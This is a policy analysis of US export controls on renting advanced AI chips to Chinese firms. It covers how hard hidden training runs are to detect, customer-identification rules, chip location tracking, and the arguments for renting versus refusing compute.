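The purpose of a small job is even harder to determine. A hospital summarizing patient records and an intelligence service summarizing stolen emails might run the same open model on the same number of chips, and the provider would see almost identical power and network use.

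### A training run that is hard to hide

Suppose a customer wants to train a model with 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision, half its 8-bit rate, and the customer gets 40 percent of that in practice. The number of chips it needs is:

10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000) ≈ 32,000

At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the bill would be about $139 million. If each chip used 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, the cluster would draw about 45 megawatts. According to National Law Review, BIS's May 2025 guidance encouraged exporters to scrutinize data centers above 10 megawatts more closely. Very few companies place orders this large, so the provider's sales staff would know the customer well, or at least the people who claim to represent it.

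The table shows how much less conspicuous the customer is if it divides the work or only runs a finished model. We assume that a one-trillion-parameter model takes up one terabyte and that the customer runs it on H200s, which have the same computing power as H100s but more memory (141 gigabytes each).

| Job | Chips at each provider | Compared with the November rule's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Training at one provider | 32,000 | 42 times as large |
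| The same training, split among 10 providers | 3,200 | 4 times as large |
| The same training, split among 50 providers | 640 | Below it |
| Running a finished one-trillion-parameter model | 16 | About 2 percent of it |

Splitting a training run between providers can slow it down. Chips that train one model together normally combine their results after every step. For a one-trillion-parameter model, that could mean sending 2 terabytes between sites, which takes 160 seconds over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection. A step might otherwise take only a few seconds. Developers can combine results less often, but the model may then learn less from the same amount of computing. The sites would also exchange large amounts of data on a regular schedule, which each provider could notice.

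BIS would count the capacity of linked data centers together, but no single provider sees the total. Each would have to know about the others or report to an office that adds up the numbers.

Running a finished model avoids these problems. Sixteen chips fit in two ordinary servers, and thousands of businesses rent that many. A company could serve many users by renting a few servers from each of several providers, because the servers don't need to exchange data with one another.

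### Can software recognize training?

In 2024, *Governing Through the Cloud* proposed that cloud providers list the few hardware combinations they offer that suit frontier training, ask customers to declare what their large jobs are for, and check whether each job behaved as declared. The check works because training produces a different pattern of chip activity from running a finished model. During training, the chips calculate the model's prediction for each piece of text and then work backward to adjust its weights. The second step takes about twice as much computing as the first, and running a finished model doesn't require it.

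In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether ordinary readings from the chip are enough to detect training. They recorded nine measurements once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, over 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip. A classifier trained on these readings distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy, without access to the customer's data or model weights.

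As with filters for API accounts, most alarms would be false if hidden training were rare. The classifier caught 98.9 percent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of other work. If 100 out of 10,000 jobs were secretly training models, it would catch about 99 of them and flag 303 innocent ones. A provider could set the classifier to flag fewer jobs, but it would then miss more training.

In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against customers who disguise their work. Rahman and Tajdari ran such a test over five rounds, improving the disguises and the classifier in turn. Detection of a new disguise fell to 43 to 87 percent when the person hiding the training could study an earlier version of the classifier. Disguised training spread over several chips was much easier to catch, with at least 99.6 percent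 detected. But the tests used at most eight chips at a time, so this result may not carry over to thousands.

Readings from the chip are only as trustworthy as the software that reports them. A provider can usually trust them if it controls the machine's underlying software and the customer only runs programs on it, but a customer that rents bare machines may control that software too. A data center operator helping its customer could also send false readings to a regulator.

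Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a current probe around the power cables of an H200 chip. From 930 five-second recordings, they could distinguish training, running a finished model and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. They then tried four ways of disguising training as use of a finished model, which slowed the training by 28 to 69 percent. For three of the disguises, a classifier that had not been trained on the disguise still caught at least 99 percent of the training. For the fourth, it caught 48 to 88 percent, rising to at least 98 percent once they added a rule to look for a brief dip in power. All these results are from a single chip, and installing a probe on each of 32,000 chips would be a large job.

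A meter on the whole building would be much simpler. When many chips train a model together, they alternate about once a second between calculation, which uses a lot of power, and communication, which uses less. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that follows this rhythm even as it speeds up or slows down. From five minutes of readings, it detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. There are 288 five-minute periods in a day, so an inspector who treated each one separately would get about three false alarms a day from a data center where no training was happening.

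The researchers' best disguise hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods, but over a full day the detection method still caught at least 87 percent of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per run. In small-scale tests, disguised training also needed 93 to 267 percent more computing to reach the same result. If that held at full scale, the customer in the example would need 62,000 to 118,000 chips instead of 32,000.

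This method is promising, but Kimpson and colleagues used simulated power data rather than readings from a real data center. The method also flags other workloads with a similar rhythm.

These methods can show that someone is training a model, but not which company it is for. The November rule also applies to most uses of the chips, so a data center can need a license even if its Chinese customers never train anything. Detection might help BIS check claims to the exemption for recommendation systems, but companies train those systems too, so BIS would need to know what kind of model was being trained.

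### Rules on identifying customers

Banks have had to identify their customers under federal rules since 2003. On January 29, 2024, Commerce proposed similar rules for American companies that rent out computing infrastructure. The companies would have had to run a customer identification program and report when foreigners used their services to train large AI models. Commerce could also have restricted access for customers or countries involved in malicious hacking. Mondaq doubted that rules written for banks would suit cloud companies without further changes.

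The reporting requirement came from an order that President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump rescinded in January 2025. The identification requirement was also based on an order that Trump signed in January 2021, so Commerce could probably still finish that part of the rule. The department took comments until April 29, 2024, but does not appear to have issued a final rule as of early December 2026.

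The November 2026 rule imposes identity checks indirectly, through the companies that supply chips. A supplier should find out how a foreign data center screens its customers, including whether anyone in China or another restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data center refuses or can't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about a forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. This gives data centers a strong reason to question their customers, because a data center that can't answer the supplier may not get more chips.

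Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that operators may also need to know who their customers' customers are, and that existing contracts may not entitle them to this information. For example, an operator in Johor with a seven-year lease might have to persuade a reseller to share its customer list, which the reseller probably wouldn't want a competitor to see.

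The rule doesn't cover chips in the United States, so a data center in Virginia can rent them to the same customers without making these checks.

### The Cloud Security Act

Current law generally forbids American cloud companies from giving customers' records to the government, so a company that reports a suspicious customer may be taking a legal risk. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act on June 26, 2026. The bill would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by customers linked to American adversaries, according to a release from Gottheimer's office, *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026).

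It is less clear whether the bill would also require companies to check who their customers are. In the same release, Moolenaar said it would "require them" to protect their products by verifying users' identities. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026) also says the bill would require know-your-customer rules to determine whether certain foreign organizations are training models in American data centers. Requiring these checks would have a very different effect from permitting companies to report what they notice, because a company that only has permission to report can still choose not to look, and may lose a large customer if it looks.

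Voluntary reports could still help detect training runs split across providers, because Commerce could compare what several providers submit. But an ordinary Chinese firm usually needs no license to rent chips in Virginia, so providers would need guidance on what counts as misuse. The bill does not appear to have advanced since June, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by January 3.

Identity checks on cloud customers, like those on API customers, raise concerns about cost and privacy, which Caixin Global (2026) reported after the House passed RASA. A rule limited to very large rentals would affect few customers, but it would also miss most people who only want to run a finished model.

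### What location checks add

The Chip Security Act has much better prospects because it is one of the three bills cleared for the defense package. It would direct Commerce to require a way of detecting whether advanced chips sent abroad have gone to a forbidden country. The version that a House committee approved in March would give Commerce up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement (quoted in Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). Eastland reports that the three bills changed little in negotiations.

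Commerce could send inspectors, accept signed statements from companies or require chips to report their location over the internet. Rehman criticizes the committee's text because it calls for "periodic" inspections rather than random ones, and an operator that knows the date could move things around beforehand.

One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a message. If a server in Singapore gets an answer within 2 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 200 kilometers away, because of the speed of light in glass fiber. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers from Singapore, would need at least 38 milliseconds. The method works only if the chip signs its reply with a secret key that nobody can copy to another machine.

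The chip industry has questioned whether any of this is practical. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm this. In September CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, found that having chips report their location would be the cheapest method, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

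Nvidia has since made the industry's objection harder to defend. At the end of November, it said it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialize in AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips' locations for government audits.

Location checks could catch a chip smuggled from Malaysia into China, but they would not detect a rental. The 2,304 chips that INF Tech uses in Jakarta would pass every location check because they are where the seller said they would be, even though the person giving them instructions is in Shanghai. Fleet Intelligence also monitors how chips perform, so it might collect some of the readings that can reveal training, but these would not identify the customer either.

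The act also would not let anyone switch off a diverted chip. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill next year that would require each advanced chip to verify that it had a license to operate before it connected. If the data center's operator held the license, Commerce would still depend on that operator to find out who was renting the chip.

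## Is it safer to rent computing power to rivals or to refuse it?

Even if cloud companies could identify every customer, the American government would still have to decide whether to let Chinese companies rent advanced chips. Some analysts think renting them out earns money and gives the United States some control over how a rival uses its technology. Others think it helps China build models that the United States can never take back.

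### The case for renting

RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025) came out days after President Trump said Nvidia would pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from selling H20 chips to China. RAND objected that a sold chip cannot be recovered and goes into a data center with unknown users. A rented chip stays with the cloud company, which can check customers for military ties and shut off access if relations worsen. The chipmaker earns money by selling the chip to the cloud company, which then earns additional revenue by renting it out. Each rental renewal also gives Washington a chance to bargain, whereas a company that buys chips replaces them only every three or four years.

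RAND compares renting with selling, so its case for renting is weaker if the alternative is to do neither. A government that refuses to rent doesn't need to be able to cut off access.

The rental market also differs from the one RAND describes, in which companies like Amazon and Microsoft keep physical possession of the chips. In the best-documented rentals, the chips are in Southeast Asia, often with a local operator, and Washington can cut off the customer only by pressuring that operator. Many contracts run for five to seven years, so they come up for renewal less often than a buyer replaces its chips. BIS could address this by granting one-year licenses.

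In *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, Tan (2026) sets out both sides and adds that renting may help American intelligence. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect information from American cloud companies about foreigners abroad, so it might learn how quickly Chinese models are improving. But Tan thinks this is why Chinese companies prefer data centers in third countries. The November 2026 rule doesn't restrict rentals in Virginia, so it could still lead some of them to rent there.

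Tan also describes an argument for waiting. The United States can cut off China's access only once, so it might save the threat until Chinese AI becomes more dangerous. Acting early could also provoke China to retaliate, and China controls 93 percent of the world's magnet manufacturing, on which American weapons makers depend. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, thinks such fears have already made Washington too cautious and that it may be trading a long-term technological advantage for short-term stability. Waiting also gives Chinese companies more time to train models.

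Another argument is that American chips reduce demand for Chinese ones. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) warns that depriving China of American chips will push it to develop better ones of its own. The article is about sales, but a company that can rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia also has less reason to buy from Huawei. After the November rule, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance all began planning to move part of their Nvidia budgets to Chinese suppliers, which supports this argument.

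CNAS's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* (2025) argues that using American chips is unlikely to make China depend on them for long. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) likewise finds no sign that selling H200s has slowed China's effort to replace American technology. The Chinese government can also tell companies to buy domestic chips even if they would prefer American ones. Renting may even make this policy easier to sustain, because a company can fill its data centers in China with Huawei chips and still train its best models on Nvidia chips abroad. Huawei probably loses some orders to rentals, but fewer than it would if Chinese companies were free to choose their chips.

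### The case for refusing

In February 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and people from three other organizations urged the Senate to pass RASA. One of them was Chris McGuire, the former White House official who criticized the Megaspeed listing. The group argued that Chinese companies use rented American chips to train models for military modernization, mass surveillance and intelligence work. These models also compete with American ones, so some of American cloud companies' rental income comes at the expense of American AI developers.

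The signatories wanted BIS to have the power to restrict rentals, but did not ask for a complete ban. Two House committee chairmen, Rick Crawford and Brian Mast, took a harder line in April in the House Intelligence Committee's *Chairmen Crawford, Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China* (2026). They listed remote access, smuggling and distillation among the ways China is trying to "cheat and steal its way to winning", and called for ending Beijing's access to American and allied technology.

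Supporters of refusal also doubt that cloud companies can keep military users out. The February letter cites a Georgetown University study of thousands of AI-related contracts from the Chinese military, in which nearly three-quarters of the suppliers were civilian companies with no state ownership ties. A cloud company that checked only for military or government owners would have accepted most of them. It also could not easily tell whether a model was for civilian or military use.

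Rented chips can also help with work that the cloud company never sees. Suppose a Chinese company owns 100,000 chips in China and needs 60,000 of them to serve its users, leaving 40,000 for training. If it rents 60,000 similar chips abroad to serve its users, it can train on all 100,000 of its own. BIS might have approved the rental for a harmless shopping assistant, but the company would have two and a half times as many chips for training. The actual gain would be smaller, because many of the chips already in China are less suited to training.

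### What would canceling the service undo?

A cloud company can take back its chips, but not always what the customer has gained from them.

| Use | What cancellation stops | What the customer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model on rented chips | Further training there | The model |
| Running its own model for customers | The service, until it finds other chips | The model |
| Querying an American model | Further answers | Answers it has saved |

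Training gives the customer the most lasting benefit. In the earlier example, a customer needed about 32,000 H100s for 90 days to train a large model. If the cloud company cancels after that, the customer already has the finished model. Even if it cancels on day 45, the customer probably has a half-trained model that it could finish on other chips, because developers save copies of the weights during training in case a machine fails.

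With a five-year contract, the same customer could train about 20 such models, one after another. If the cloud company canceled after a year, the customer would have trained only four. Canceling can therefore slow a rival, but it can't undo the progress the rival made during the rental.

The benefit of canceling a rival company's future training depends on what the United States is worried about. Canceling does a lot to protect a commercial lead, because a model near the frontier today will probably be well behind it in two years. But an intelligence agency that wants to sort stolen emails may not need a newer model. The company could also use the model it has already trained to produce training data for the next one, or publish its weights, which nobody could then withdraw.

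Canceling a rental has more effect when the customer is using the chips to run a finished model than when it is training one. The customer's users lose the service at once, and the customer must find other chips to restore it. A popular chatbot might need tens of thousands of chips, which would be hard to replace quickly. But one copy of a trillion-parameter model needs only about 16 H200s, and a military unit could probably get that many from smugglers. Cutting off this kind of rental would therefore hurt a large consumer business more than a small military user.

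API access to an American model is the easiest kind of access to revoke, as Anthropic's shutdown in June 2026 showed. After a cutoff, the customer keeps the code or other work the model has already produced. A customer that had saved enough answers for distillation would also keep any model it trained on them.

BIS could therefore be stricter about training than about running finished models. The November rule mostly doesn't make this distinction. It sets one threshold for computing power, and Jones Day notes that it also covers access used to train or supply models for companies in restricted countries. BIS could still do so in individual licenses, for example by letting a company rent chips only to run a finished model and requiring the data center to look for signs of training. Even then, some training might escape detection, and the company could train models on chips in China that the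 rental freed up.

### The chips Washington agreed to sell

While Congress debated rentals, BIS was approving outright sales of advanced chips to China. Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H200 to Chinese companies, and BIS set the conditions the next month. China could buy no more than half the number of chips sold in the United States, and the US government would take up to 25 percent of the revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*. Exporters also had to show that a sale would not reduce supply for American customers and that the Chinese buyer had procedures for screening its own customers, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026).

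The size of the program became public on November 19, 2026, when Mast released the license data. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), and BIS had approved 879,868, according to Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026). The approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026 and cover Nvidia's H200 and a similar AMD chip, the MI325X.

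Tencent got approval for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and BYD for 4,000, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The Pentagon lists all four as companies with alleged ties to the Chinese military. Together they account for about 31 percent of the approved chips.

Most of the approved chips probably never reached China. By May, about ten companies had permission to buy H200s but none had received any. Jeffrey Kessler of BIS told Congress in July that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). Mathur writes that the released data still lists several of the largest orders as "not shipped". Nvidia said in November that it had stopped shipping H200s to China. Eastland reports that it made $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the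 three months ending in October. Nvidia's decision does not apply to AMD, whose approvals include 75,000 chips for the ride-hailing company Didi.

If every approved chip had arrived, China would have gained about 880,000 H100-equivalents, counting AMD's chips the same as Nvidia's. That is more than King's lower estimate of all the computing power Chinese companies rent abroad. The United States would also have had less control over these chips than over rented ones. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that opposes the sales, reports that Chinese buyers had to agree to inspections, but that Kessler did not say whether any had taken place. The Institute for Security and Technology says the license conditions are hard to audit once the chips are in China.

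### What could China use instead?

The benefit of refusing to rent depends on how much computing power Chinese companies can get elsewhere. The table assumes that they rent 670,000 H100-equivalents, King's lower figure, and have about 2 million from other sources, including smuggled chips. The last column shows the share of their total computing power they would lose if all rentals ended and they could not replace the lost capacity.

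| Approved chips that reach China | Computing power apart from rentals | Loss if rentals end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 million | 25% |
| All 880,000 that BIS approved | 2.9 million | 19% |
| All 3.4 million that companies requested | 5.4 million | 11% |

Even these percentages hold only if Chinese companies don't buy more chips to replace the ones they can no longer rent. If they did, and BIS approved the sales, the computing power would move from Malaysia to China, and the United States would lose its chance to cut off the service while gaining very little in return. Refusing rentals while freely selling similar chips therefore gives the United States the least control of any combination.

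People on both sides of the chip sales debate agree that the total amount of computing power matters. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) made this point in a letter opposing H200 sales. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Noah Tan, AI Frontiers, 2026) makes it too, but accepts that some sales will happen and says the rules should keep America's total ahead. If BIS used that standard, it would have good reason to count rented and sold chips toward the same limit.

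Chinese companies' access to chips also depends on Beijing. After Washington allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, Chinese authorities told AI companies not to buy the chips, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over*. If Beijing also told companies not to buy H200s, they would depend more on rented computing power and lose more if the United States cut it off.

China could not quickly make enough chips to replace those its companies rent. In a Hudson Institute text, David Feith cites estimates that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, against 6.89 million for the United States. If a B300 counts as 2.5 H100s, as a B200 does, Huawei's output is about 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents. That is well short of the 670,000 that Chinese companies rent, and they already want more Chinese chips than they can get.

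Ending rentals would hurt China most while its chip production is small. Refusal may make Chinese chipmakers grow faster, as Brookings argues, but they can't build new factories within a few months. If Huawei could eventually supply enough good chips, a Chinese company that lost its rental in Malaysia could buy replacements at home. American cloud companies would then lose revenue, and the United States would gain little security.
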